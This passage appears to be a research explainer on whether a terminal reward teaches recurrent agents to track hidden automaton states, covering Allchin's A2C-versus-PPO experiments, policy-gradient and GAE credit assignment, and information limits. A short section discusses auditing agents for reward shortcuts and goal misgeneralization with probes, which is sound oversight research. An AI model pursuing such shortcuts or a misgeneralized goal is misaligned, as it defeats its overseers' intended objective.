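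A successful edit can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with one component that correlates with a property but has no effect on the output, and another that could affect the output but is normally inactive. An edit along a direction that combines the two can change the output as expected by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. To check for this, researchers can remove the part of the direction that has no effect and repeat the edit. If the result is about the same, this explanation is less likely. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many editing methods also push activity outside the range the network naturally produces, which can be harmless or harmful. Allchin compares edits with random ones of the same size, but this doesn't rule out either problem.

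### Auditing agents for reward shortcuts

Allchin proposes using these tests to audit agents for shortcuts that earn reward in training, and links them to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to new situations but serve a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Allchin notes that earlier demonstrations relied on behaviour and defined the intended goal informally. In a hidden automaton, the auditor knows both the best possible reward and the true state.

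An auditor who sees only rewards can measure how far the agent falls short of the optimum and how much worse it does on episodes longer than those in training. Across Allchin's suite of designed tasks, both measures correlated only weakly with the probe gap, with Spearman rank correlations of −0.29 for the shortfall and −0.25 for the drop on longer episodes. With only 15 tasks, correlations of this size are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one. The individual tasks are more persuasive evidence that the shortfall is a poor guide to the probe gap. On the nine tasks where agents fell at least 0.25 short of the optimum, probe gaps ranged from +0.03 on the barcode task to +0.65 on ends_with_101. An agent that doesn't represent the state may need a better training signal or more informative observations, while one that represents it but plays badly needs to learn better actions.

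Reward was better at detecting failures than at diagnosing them. In an earlier analysis of the random automata, with fewer training runs, Allchin counted 109 perception gaps. Their median normalized reward was 0.45, and only two exceeded 0.85. Most agents that lacked the state were therefore visibly failing, and only a few would have required a probe to detect the problem.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming them by other means, such as edits. In an audit, low recovery would be a reason to test the agent on longer or unusual cases. High recovery would not rule out goal misgeneralization, because an agent can track the state accurately and use it to pursue the wrong goal. Allchin's audit also requires someone to write down the automaton, which is easy for a barcode but may be harder for a customer support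 procedure.

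## How a reward at the end changes what a network remembers

Training changes what a network remembers by changing its weights. When the only reward comes at the end, the training method has to compute every change from the record of the episode and a final 1 or 0. Policy-gradient methods do this by estimating the gradient of the success rate, which gives, for each weight, how fast success would rise if that weight increased. They then adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that raises success.

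### From the reward to the policy

Let τ be a complete episode, p(τ) its probability under the current weights and R(τ) its reward. The success rate is J = Σ p(τ) R(τ), summed over all possible episodes. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights,

∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ).

The probability of an episode is the agent's action probabilities multiplied by the environment's own probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on the network's weights. That leaves

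∇J = E[R × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ)],

where E is the average over episodes, the sum covers the steps the agent controls, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of the chosen action given the memory hₜ. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives a version of this formula for tasks with hidden states, in which the policy can be a recurrent network. The formula requires no knowledge of the environment's rules and no labels for the latent state.

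A win makes every action in the episode more likely to recur after the same history, including actions that made no difference, while a loss changes nothing. Over many episodes, helpful actions turn up in more wins than unhelpful ones, so their probability rises on balance. Working out which earlier actions or memories contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment, and this basic method does it only by averaging over episodes.

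### From the action to the memory

The same gradient also changes the memory. Because hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), the probability of an action depends on the weights inside f at that step and at every step before it. By the chain rule, the effect of a weight w at an earlier step k is

(∂log π(aₜ | hₜ) / ∂hₜ) × (∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ × … × ∂hₖ₊₁/∂hₖ) × (∂hₖ/∂w).

The first factor measures how the action's probability changes with the memory. The middle factors trace the change in memory back to step k, and the last measures how w affects what the network stores at that step. Adding these products over all earlier steps gives the total effect of w on the action's probability. The reward only multiplies this total, so the chain rule runs from the action back to the memory, not through the environment.

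Suppose the six-step parity episode opens with 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the agent sends a 1 and wins. The update makes a 1 more likely after this history, partly by shifting the memory at step six towards values that lead to a 1. If the third symbol had been a 0, only a 0 would have won, and the update would have shifted the memory the opposite way. If the network starts with the same memory after both histories, the changes to the output layers cancel over many episodes, because the same memory would have to produce both symbols. The changes to f don't have to cancel, because they can affect how the network processes the third symbol. Terminal reward can therefore teach the network to store different memories for the two histories, even though nobody labelled the difference.

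An early step can have very little effect on the gradient. In *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024) analyse a simple recurrent network in which the influence of an input from k steps back on the gradient is multiplied by wᵏ, where w is the weight on the previous memory. With w = 0.9, an input from 30 steps back keeps about 4% of its influence. They prove that a wide enough network can learn near-optimal policies for tasks that need only short-term memory. For long-term dependencies, the width and the number of updates required can grow exponentially. A GRU's gates can reduce this problem by preserving memory entries.

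Parity is further complicated by a problem that remains even when the gradient reaches every step. In a purely linear memory, each past symbol contributes separately. Under random play, no single symbol is correlated with the parity of two or more symbols, so the updates to the memory average exactly zero. A GRU is nonlinear and can respond to combinations of symbols, but a randomly initialized one probably responds only weakly to the combination that gives the parity of a long string. This is less of a problem in short episodes. Allchin drew episode lengths evenly from 4 to 32, so about 13,000 of the 384,000 episodes in a typical training run had only four steps.

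### Baselines and noise

The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the average of ∇log π over actions sampled from the policy is zero. Subtracting a baseline from the reward therefore doesn't change the expected gradient, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action at that step.

To see why a baseline helps, suppose a parity agent picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let z be the network's raw score in favour of picking 1. The gradient of the log probability with respect to z is +0.5 after a 1 and −0.5 after a 0. If the agent controls the last step and the count is odd, picking 1 wins and picking 0 loses. Without a baseline, the update to z is +0.5 after a win and 0 after a loss. With a baseline of 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 after a win and −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25 after a loss. The average update is the same, but with the baseline every episode moves z in the right direction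 by the same amount.

An earlier action in the same episode has no effect on the outcome if the agent plays randomly afterwards, so its update is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. These updates average to zero, but each one is as large as the useful update. At c = 0.5, a 32-step episode that ends on the agent's turn contains one useful update and about 15 or 16 random ones. If the environment draws the last symbol, all the updates are random.

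The baseline is usually a value function, V, the network's learned prediction of the final reward from the current history. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the goal as estimating the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's average choice at that point. A2C, the weaker of the two methods in Allchin's experiments, uses this kind of baseline.

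### Dividing credit over the episode

Broadcast credit gives every action in the episode the same multiplier, the final reward R. Discounted credit gives an action with s steps after it γˢR, where γ is slightly below 1. Allchin used γ = 0.99, so the first action of a 32-step episode gets 0.99³¹, or 73%, of the last action's credit. Discounting reduces the noise from early actions but undervalues the early actions that matter. Schulman and colleagues explain that it mostly removes effects that arrive more than about 1 / (1 − γ) steps later. That is 100 steps here, longer than any of Allchin's training episodes, so discounting alone wouldn't remove an early action's effect.

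Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, also uses changes in the value function. It first computes

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

at each step, where rₜ is the reward at that step, and then estimates the advantage as δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ and so on. If an action raises the predicted chance of success from 50% to 75%, it earns credit immediately, whatever happens afterwards. The parameter λ controls how much the estimate relies on these predictions. At λ = 1 the predictions in the middle cancel, leaving the discounted return minus the baseline, which is noisy but does not depend on V being accurate. Lower values reduce the noise but introduce bias when V is wrong.

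In parity, even a perfect value function provides little learning signal for early actions. Both states have the same chance of success until the last symbol, whether play is random or optimal. The value function is therefore flat, and every δ before the last step is zero, apart from a small effect of the discount. A value function could be more useful in mod_3. Success is impossible from remainder 2 with one step left, so an action that avoids that remainder could earn credit before the episode ends. But the value function would first have to learn to track the remainder, because it receives only the same input as the agent.

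When only the last δ carries information, GAE multiplies it by (γλ)ˢ to credit an action with s steps after it. With Allchin's settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this factor is 0.54 for s = 10 and 0.15 for s = 31. The credit would fade faster without an effect that *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) calls tail-mass collapse. GAE takes a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. In a finite episode, the estimate that uses the actual outcome also gets all the weight meant for estimates that would look past the end. For s = 10, this raises its weight from 3% to 60%.

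The fading matters much more when a language model writes thousands of tokens (pieces of words) before it gets a reward. At λ = 0.95 and with no discount, 0.6% of the reward reaches a token 100 steps from the end. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) first trained the value function on responses from a fixed policy, then used λ = 1 for the value function while keeping λ at 0.95 for the policy. The model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and their experiments indicated that both changes were necessary. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both. The reward still came only at the end, so the earlier failure was due to how the method used it.

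### How a random symbol hides an earlier action

Delay alone does not explain why parity is hard. In the recall task from the first section, the agent had to name a bit up to 128 steps after seeing it, but the rewarded action came at the end, so the agent only had to remember the bit during the delay. In parity, chance also affects what happens between an agent's early actions and the reward.

Suppose the agent acts at step t and the environment later draws one symbol at random. After that draw, the count is equally likely to be even or odd, whichever it was before. The agent's chance of success is therefore the same whether it sent a 0 or a 1 at step t, as long as its later actions don't respond to what happened. When training starts, the agent's own later symbols are also close to random, so its action on the last step is almost the only one that affects its chance of success.

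Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this kind of problem, rather than the rarity of rewards, makes credit assignment hard. Adding 1 to the reward at every step would give the agent feedback each time but wouldn't help it learn. They measure how much information an action carries about the return once the state is known. In parity under random play, an action on the last step carries one bit and every earlier action carries none. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise distinguishes actions whose effects are merely delayed from actions that have little influence because the environment is highly random.

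In the mod_k tasks with odd k, the effect of an early action fades more gradually. If r random digits remain, there are 2ʳ equally likely endings. The number of winning endings differs by at most one between any two remainders, so the current remainder changes the chance of success by at most 1/2ʳ. Allchin's exact calculations give a difference of 0.5 after one random digit, 0.25 after two, 0.125 after three and less than 0.001 after ten. In the workflow_api task, by contrast, the agent succeeds by completing a series of steps that later symbols cannot undo, so random symbols never weaken the difference between having finished and having failed.

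### Allchin's bound

Allchin turns this observation into a limit on the expected gradient from an early action, assuming broadcast credit. The proof has three parts.

The lemma limits the size of the expected gradient from a single step. Let d be the difference in the chance of success between the best and worst actions at that step, and let B be an upper limit on the average size of ∇log π. The expected gradient is at most ½dB. To prove this, Allchin subtracts a baseline halfway between the best and worst chances of success, so no action is more than d/2 from the baseline. The lemma holds for any policy that depends only on the observed history. If the action has no effect on the chance of success, d is zero and so is the expected gradient.

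The proposition shows how random symbols shrink d. It applies to permutation automata, in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state, and it requires two assumptions. One is that a random symbol always shrinks the differences in value between states by at least a factor σ, with σ below 1. (Allchin measures these differences by the length of the vector of values after subtracting their mean.) The other is that the agent's later actions depend neither on the action at step t nor on any symbol after it. Then, if the environment controls k of the later steps,

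d ≤ 2√|Q| σᵏ,

where |Q| is the number of states. The proof works backwards from the end, where accepting states are worth 1 and the others 0. Each step under the agent's control replaces the values with an average of reordered copies of themselves, which cannot increase the differences. Each step under the environment's control shrinks them by at least σ.

The corollary averages over who controls each step. A later step leaves the differences no larger with probability c, and multiplies them by at most σ with probability 1 − c. With s later steps, the expected gradient is therefore at most

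B√|Q| (c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ.

For parity, σ is 0 because one random symbol removes the difference completely. For mod_k with odd k, σ is cos(π/k), which is about 0.81 for mod_5. The table shows how quickly the bound falls at c = 0.5. Since d cannot exceed 1, the lemma already limits the gradient to ½B, so the corollary helps only when its bound is below ½B.

| Task | σ | Decay factor after 10 later steps | Later steps before the bound is below ½B |
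|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 0 | 0.001 | 2 |
| mod_3 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 5 |
| mod_5 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 15 |
| mod_11 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 93 |

The bound is strong for parity and weak for the larger counters. With ten steps to go in mod_5, it allows a gradient of 0.82B, more than the lemma does. For mod_11, it adds nothing in episodes of up to 32 steps. Under random play, the true effect of an early action fades much faster than the bound does, as the 1/2ʳ rule shows, and about equally fast for every odd k. The table therefore doesn't rank the tasks by difficulty.

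### Why the bound does not rule out learning

Allchin presents the result as a possible explanation for failures on parity, not as an impossibility proof. The assumption about later actions is most plausible at the start of training, when a policy hasn't learned to respond to what it sees. A policy that does respond can violate the assumption, for example by repeating a random symbol to cancel it, as described earlier. If the environment draws a 1 at step four and the agent repeats it at step five, the parity after step five again depends on the action at step three. A network could learn to do this before it learns to keep a running count. Allchin has not shown that policies in training satisfy the assumption.

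The network also uses the same weights at every step. An action on the last step has a large effect on success, and its gradient passes back through the whole memory. Any change it makes to how f updates the count also applies earlier in the episode. The bound doesn't limit learning that happens this way.

The bound is about early actions, while parity depends mainly on early memory. No particular early action is necessary, so giving early actions no credit would be harmless if credit for the last action were enough to train the network to remember. But the agent probably loses the easiest lessons. At step three it would need the parity of only two symbols, but in a long episode almost no credit reaches that step. Most of the useful gradient comes from the last step, where the string is longest and, for the reason given earlier, the network's response to its parity is probably weakest. This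 explanation would fit Allchin's finding that A2C stayed at random play on parity while PPO sometimes did better, but neither the bound nor the experiments establish it.

### One bit per episode

Another argument starts from how little information a binary reward contains. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, estimates that policy-gradient methods learn roughly one bit per episode. The update from an episode is ∇log p(τ) multiplied by the advantage. Given the training history, ∇log p(τ) contains no information about which outcomes earn reward, so all such information must come from the advantage. If the advantage can take only two values, the update contains at most one bit of information about the reward, however many weights it changes.

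One bit is the limit for an agent that succeeds half the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the formula

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the success rate. An episode carries 0.81 bits at a success rate of one in four and 0.54 bits at one in eight. An agent that never succeeds learns nothing. Thinking Machines also notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because an agent that learns to predict its observations could extract much more from each episode.

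The company used the argument to predict that reinforcement learning would need few trainable weights. It trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. The researchers froze a language model with 8 billion weights and trained only an add-on with 3 million. This worked as well as training the full model.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) uses the same limit to argue that reinforcement learning could produce narrower abilities than learning to predict text. Text prediction gives a language model roughly 3 bits per token for most of training. A reward after 10,000 tokens gives it less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a reward after a million tokens gives it less than a millionth of a bit per token. According to the article, these figures are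 ceilings on what a model could learn, and a bit about whether the task succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a random online comment.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, use that last point to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models. Features of an answer that affect success are correlated with the reward, so over repeated attempts their effects add up while irrelevant variation cancels. Training a model to imitate written solutions provides more information but doesn't separate the useful part from incidental wording. In their experiment, a model that started at 76% on school mathematics problems reached 91% after reinforcement learning changed just 13 numbers, compared with 83% after imitation changed the same 13. The model could already solve most of the problems, and Morris and colleagues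 note that models of this family may have seen similar examples before. The result shows that a few bits can be enough to improve an existing ability, but a network with random weights has much more to learn.

### Do the automata tasks run out of bits?

None of these works applies the argument to hidden automata, but a rough calculation is straightforward. The tasks suit it well because the environment draws symbols the same way in every state. Watching the symbols therefore reveals nothing about the automaton's rule, which the agent can learn only from the reward.

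An automaton with 11 states and two symbols has a transition table with 22 entries, each of which is one of the 11 states, so the table takes 22 × log₂ 11, or about 76 bits, to write down. Allchin's standard training run has 6,000 updates of 64 episodes each, or 384,000 episodes. On mod_11, random play succeeds about one time in 11, which gives at most 0.44 bits per episode. Even if the success rate never improved, the run would supply up to about 169,000 bits, more than 2,000 times the size of the table. For parity, the table takes only 4 bits, and a program that checked all 16 possible tables against the results could usually identify the rule within a few dozen episodes, but A2C was still performing at the level of random play after 960,000 episodes.

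The agent may need to learn more or less than 76 bits. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that an optimal policy conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, or 11 bits for 11 states and two actions. An agent might therefore need fewer bits than the full table contains. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the state and that every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, so it doesn't apply directly to a hidden automaton.

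However, the table is a short description only for someone who already knows that the environment is an 11-state automaton. The GRU isn't given that structure and has to encode the rule in about 63,000 weights. At 2 bits per weight, a storage capacity that Thinking Machines cites from earlier research, specifying every weight would take about 126,000 bits, close to the total available for mod_11. Many settings of the weights would implement the same rule, so training shouldn't need to specify every weight, but nobody knows how many bits it does need. That total is also only an upper limit, and a policy-gradient method may use little of it.

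Even with these uncertainties, a shortage of information in the rewards doesn't convincingly explain the failures, least of all on parity. The rewards contain the information, but in a form that policy gradients have trouble using. Under random play, the whole string determines the outcome of a parity episode, but any part that omits even one symbol is statistically independent of that outcome. A program that compares whole strings with their outcomes can find the rule quickly, whereas a policy gradient has to find it through small changes in the probability of individual actions. If this is the obstacle, a better training method should recover more of the state from the same rewards.

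## Changing the training method

In Allchin's first experiments, which used A2C, even the GRU failed to learn the latent state. On parity, the agents' normalized reward was 0.66, about the same as random play. To find out whether A2C or the terminal reward caused the failure, Allchin kept the reward and replaced A2C with PPO (proximal policy optimization).

### How PPO differs from A2C

A2C and PPO both use a batch of episodes to make actions with positive advantages more likely. A2C makes one adjustment and discards the batch. PPO goes through the batch several times, usually in smaller pieces. If it makes four passes over a batch split into four pieces, for example, it makes 16 adjustments where A2C would make one.

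Reusing a batch carries a risk. The episodes show how actions turned out under the policy that played them, and each adjustment moves the network further from that policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio

ρ = π(a | h) / π_old(a | h),

where π_old is the policy that played the episodes. It maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, this removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range.

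Suppose ε is 0.2 and a parity agent is equally likely to send 0 or 1. If it sends a 1 and wins, repeated passes over that episode can raise the probability of a 1 after the same history from 50% to 60%, where ρ reaches 1.2. The episode then has no further effect on that action. If the agent loses instead, the effect stops once the probability falls to 40%. PPO can thus learn more from each episode while limiting how much one lucky win changes the policy.

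On the first adjustment, the old and new policies are identical, so ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient of ρ is then ∇π / π, which equals ∇log π, so PPO follows the same gradient as A2C. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) used this fact in *A2C is a special case of PPO* to show that A2C is PPO with particular settings. They matched the two methods' settings and trained a network with each on a simulated pole-balancing task. After 3,000 steps, the two networks were identical.

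PPO also normally estimates advantages using GAE with λ below 1, whereas A2C's usual estimate is the same as GAE with λ = 1. PPO then normalizes the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In mod_3, random play wins about a third of episodes, so with an accurate baseline a win has an advantage of 0.67 and a loss has −0.33. Normalizing changes these to 1.41 and −0.71. The direction of learning stays the same, but the size of the updates no longer depends on how much the rewards vary.

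Huang and colleagues list three further differences: the methods use different optimizers, and PPO collects longer stretches of play between updates and limits how far the value function's predictions can move. Allchin describes the stronger method as PPO for recurrent networks, with GAE and advantage normalization.

### The comparison

Before seeing any PPO results, Allchin wrote down what each explanation predicted. If A2C was the problem, PPO should raise reward and probe accuracy together. If the reward signal was the problem, changing how the method divided credit over the episode should raise probe accuracy even with the same optimizer. Allchin therefore tested each optimizer with broadcast credit and with discounted credit.

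Allchin ran each of these four combinations on parity and mod_3, with a GRU and with a network that receives only a fixed window of recent symbols. Each case had five runs from different random starting points, for 80 runs in total. The agent controlled half the steps on average. Allchin kept the network sizes, episode lengths and evaluation the same.

Replacing A2C with PPO under broadcast credit raised the probe gap from +0.01 to +0.13 on parity and from +0.02 to +0.34 on mod_3. Changing the credit scheme had a smaller effect. Under the rule Allchin had set in advance, the results favoured the explanation that A2C was the problem.

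The mod_3 result refutes the strong claim. PPO received only terminal reward, and afterwards a linear probe could read much of the state. The network probably did not represent the state from the start, because the A2C runs began with random weights in networks of the same size and their probe gaps stayed close to zero.

The parity result is less convincing. If even and odd were equally common, a gap of +0.13 would mean the probe was right 63% of the time, compared with 51% under A2C. An average this small could come from modest learning in all five runs or substantial learning in one or two. The network might also have learned only the short count described earlier, which is enough for an agent that makes the count even on every turn.

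On the other hand, the same strategy would make +0.13 more impressive than it looks. An agent that makes the count even whenever it can spends about three quarters of its steps in the even state. Always guessing "even" would then be right 75% of the time, so the gap could be at most +0.25, and +0.13 would be about half of that.

In mod_3 the agent can't reset the remainder to 0 on every turn. Sending a 0 keeps a remainder of 0 at 0, and sending a 1 takes a remainder of 1 to 0, but neither digit takes a remainder of 2 to 0. An agent that has a turn at remainder 2 must therefore carry information about the earlier symbols past that turn, so the higher probe gap on mod_3 is better evidence that reward taught the network to keep a running state.

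### Training A2C for longer

Allchin also trained A2C for five times as many episodes. On mod_3, normalized reward rose from 0.51, barely above random play, to 0.95, and the probe gap also rose. A2C could therefore learn to track the remainder from terminal reward, but it needed more training. This is a second counterexample to the strong claim, and it doesn't depend on any of PPO's changes.

An agent could hardly earn a reward this close to the optimum without responding to the symbols it sees. Always sending 0 does well in the short mod_7 episodes described earlier, but in a long mod_3 episode at c = 0.5 it does no better than random play, because the environment's symbols leave all three remainders about equally likely.

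A2C did no better than random play on parity, even with the larger budget. This may be because a single random symbol in parity erases the effect of an earlier action on the chance of success, while in mod_3 some of that effect remains. A2C might still learn parity with an even longer run or different settings, but the experiment shows that a training budget large enough for one small counter can be too small for another, even one with fewer states.

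The result also makes the optimizers harder to compare. PPO updates the weights several times per batch, so it makes more updates over the same number of episodes. Part of its advantage on mod_3 may simply be that it learns faster. A fuller comparison would report how much of the state each method had recovered after a given number of episodes and after a given number of weight updates.

### Adding rewards during the episode

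In another experiment, Allchin used reward shaping, which adds rewards before the end of the episode. Allchin calculated these rewards from the known optimal values. In a common form of shaping, the reward for each step is the change in value. For example, an agent in mod_3 at remainder 1 with two steps to go has at best a 0.56 chance of success. If it sends a 1, it moves to remainder 0, where the value is 0.75, so it immediately gets a reward of 0.19. If it sends a 0, it moves to remainder 2, from which it can't win, so it gets a reward of −0.56.

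Reward shaping changes the rewards but not the optimizer's calculations. The shaped rewards depend on the true latent state, which the agent never sees, so they can reflect the quality of an action before later random symbols obscure it. On parity and mod_3, shaped rewards produced probe gaps of +0.30 and +0.35, compared with +0.13 and +0.34 for PPO with terminal reward alone.

These results are not evidence against the strong claim, because the reward no longer comes only at the end. They do show that the optimizer and the reward can both limit how much of the state an agent recovers. PPO recovered part of the state from terminal reward, but on parity, training with a richer signal recovered more.

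The improvement on parity is harder to explain than one on mod_3 would be. Even and odd have the same optimal value until the last step, so a bonus for the change in value would add nothing before then and would only shift or rescale the final reward. The bonus could make training less noisy, but it could provide no information about which early actions were good.

### Larger counters

Allchin then trained a GRU with PPO on mod_k for k from 2 to 11, again with five runs per task. The GRU could represent the state perfectly at every k. To judge how much terminal reward had taught the GRU, Allchin compared its probe gap with the gap for a reference network that was also trained to predict the true state. In the table, the reference gap is the PPO gap divided by PPO's share, and the figures after ± are the spread between runs.

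| k | Reward from random play | PPO reward | PPO probe gap | Reference gap | PPO's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | +0.26 ± 0.01 | +0.31 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | +0.36 ± 0.03 | +0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.72 ± 0.25 | +0.24 ± 0.16 | +0.46 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | +0.30 ± 0.16 | +0.49 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | +0.33 ± 0.09 | +0.60 | 0.55 |
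| 11 | 0.23 | 0.46 ± 0.13 | +0.19 ± 0.07 | +0.61 | 0.31 |

PPO recovered nearly all of the reference gap on mod_3 but less than a third of it on mod_11. The share fell by almost half between k = 3 and k = 5, changed little up to k = 9 and then fell again. PPO's probe gap was almost as large on mod_9 as on mod_3, and its share was lower on mod_9 mainly because the reference network's gap was larger. Terminal reward therefore left more of the recoverable state unlearned on mod_9.

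The share can be high even when the task does not require the state. When k = 2, the agent can play perfectly by always sending 0, yet the probe could still read the state fairly well, probably because the state is just the latest symbol the network received. The larger odd values of k are better tests of memory.

Individual runs differed widely. On mod_5, the average and spread in the table would result if three runs had a reward of 0.92 and two had 0.42. In that case, some agents nearly solved the task while others barely improved on random play, but the runs may not have split this way. In a separate set of three runs on mod_5, Allchin obtained an average reward of 0.50 and a probe gap of +0.17, well below the five-run averages of 0.72 and +0.24. With so much variation, small differences between neighbouring values of k mean little.

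The table shows that perfect capacity, a stronger optimizer and a terminal reward don't guarantee full recovery. The experiment leaves open whether larger counters permanently limit what PPO can recover. Random play wins less often as k grows, so training starts with fewer successes to learn from, and longer training might help, as it did for A2C on mod_3.

### What the comparison leaves open

Huang and colleagues argue that studies comparing A2C with PPO are comparing two sets of PPO settings. Allchin's comparison changed several of these settings at once, so it can't show which one raised the probe gap. Any one of data reuse, clipping, GAE or normalization might account for most of the increase, or they might work only in combination.

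*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with trust region policy optimization, an older method that also limits how far each update can change the policy. Most of PPO's advantage in reward came from details that appeared only in the code or that its developers had treated as secondary, so it would have been largely wrong to credit the improvement to PPO's main idea.

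*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports a large study that tested these settings separately on other tasks. GAE appeared to work better than N-step returns, which add up the rewards from a fixed number of steps and use the value function to estimate the rest. Limiting changes to the value function's predictions hurt performance at every threshold tested. These results may not carry over to hidden automata, but they show that one of PPO's usual settings can help while another hurts.

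GAE causes a more specific problem for Allchin's design because it also divides credit among actions. In parity, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives the first action of a 32-step episode about 20% of the last action's credit, compared with 73% under discounting alone. At the start of training, the updates from early actions are mostly noise. If those updates are all about the same size before weighting, GAE removes roughly 70% of the variance they add, while discounting removes roughly 25%. What Allchin called the optimizer may therefore have changed the division of credit more than the credit scheme did.

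The small effect of discounting is therefore weak evidence that credit assignment doesn't matter. PPO may have succeeded partly because it assigned credit better. This fits Allchin's view that credit assignment and reward design, rather than network capacity, are the main limits on learning the state.

The credit-scheme test also left the reward as sparse as before. Under both schemes, the agent received one success or failure signal at the end, and only the weight given to each action changed. Terminal reward could still have been at fault if neither PPO nor discounting had raised the probe gap, but Allchin's rule would not have identified it. If discounting had raised the gap, the reward signal would have been at fault under the rule, even though the network had just learned the state from a terminal reward.

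These objections weaken the explanation of the result much more than the refutation of the strong claim, because any improvement in the experiment came from a method that received only terminal reward. The weaker claim, that recovery depends on the training method, also holds if "method" means the whole combination of settings. The experiment doesn't support the narrower conclusion that PPO's clipping rule, or any other single component, was responsible.

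The main comparison used automata with only two and three states, and the mod_k experiment went up to 11. Practical procedures may have many more states, irregular rules and noisy observations. Small tasks are enough to disprove a universal claim, but they can't show how often terminal reward would teach agents to track the state in practical procedures.

Allchin changed the interpretation of the A2C results between versions of the paper. An earlier version presented parity as a case where agents earned high reward without learning the state. But the agents did no better than random play, so they had apparently learned nothing useful, not even a successful shortcut. In the later abstract, Allchin writes that weak training "matches random play" and that high reward without learning the state is rare. Allchin also lists the training budget, the optimizer and the task's structure among the things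 that affect whether an agent learns the state. Both versions describe the recovery of the state from terminal reward as partial and variable between runs.

No other group appears to have published a replication of the comparison or a reply to it. Allchin has released the experiment code, including the training methods, probes and optimal-play calculations, so other researchers could repeat the parity and mod_3 runs while adding PPO's components to A2C one at a time.

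## Which hidden states a terminal reward teaches

With PPO and a terminal reward, the GRU learned more of the state in mod_3 than in parity, although parity has fewer states. The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of what an agent will learn from the reward. Allchin looked for a better predictor that a researcher could calculate from an automaton's transition rules before training an agent.

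### Automata that never merge two histories

Parity and mod_2 each have two states and two symbols, but their transition tables differ in one row.

| Task | Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | even | even | odd |
| parity | odd | odd | even |
| mod_2 | remainder 0 | remainder 0 | remainder 1 |
| mod_2 | remainder 1 | remainder 0 | remainder 1 |

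In parity, a history with an even count and one with an odd count will still differ after both receive the same further symbols, so every symbol since the start of the episode matters. In mod_2, a 0 sends both states to remainder 0 and a 1 sends both to remainder 1, so the state depends only on the last digit.

Parity is a permutation automaton, since no symbol sends two different states to the same state. A task has this property if no column of its transition table contains a repeated entry, ignoring unreachable states. The mod_k tasks have it when k is odd. In mod_3, for example, a 0 sends remainders 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 1, and a 1 sends them to 1, 0 and 2. When k is even, doubling merges some remainders. In mod_4, a 0 sends remainders 0 and 2 to 0, and the last two digits determine the state.

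In Allchin's non-permutation examples, an agent can generally work out what it needs from recent symbols because the automaton merges states, but this isn't true of every automaton that does so. In mod_6, remainders 0 and 3 lead to the same state whichever digit comes next. But a number's remainder after division by six determines its remainder after division by three, so an agent in mod_6 has to track everything that an agent in mod_3 does.

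Permutation structure could make learning hard because the state reflects every early action, but later random symbols hide each action's effect on the reward, as Allchin's credit bound describes.

### Why state count and delay don't decide difficulty

Allchin designed several workflow-like tasks, each to test a different explanation of what makes a task difficult. PPO trained on terminal reward alone earned high reward on all of them.

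One learnable task is the workflow_api task described earlier, which has six states. Its last stage is an absorbing state, meaning no later symbol can move the machine out of it. Another learnable task contains a latch, a bit that switches on once and stays on until the end. The agent may set the latch long before the reward arrives, so a long delay does not by itself prevent learning. A third learnable task requires the agent to meet a quota.

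The workflow_reconcile task is closer to a counter. The agent has to finish with a running total of zero. The five-state machine is a permutation automaton, but one of its symbols is a hold action that leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can bring the total to zero and hold it there for the remaining turns.

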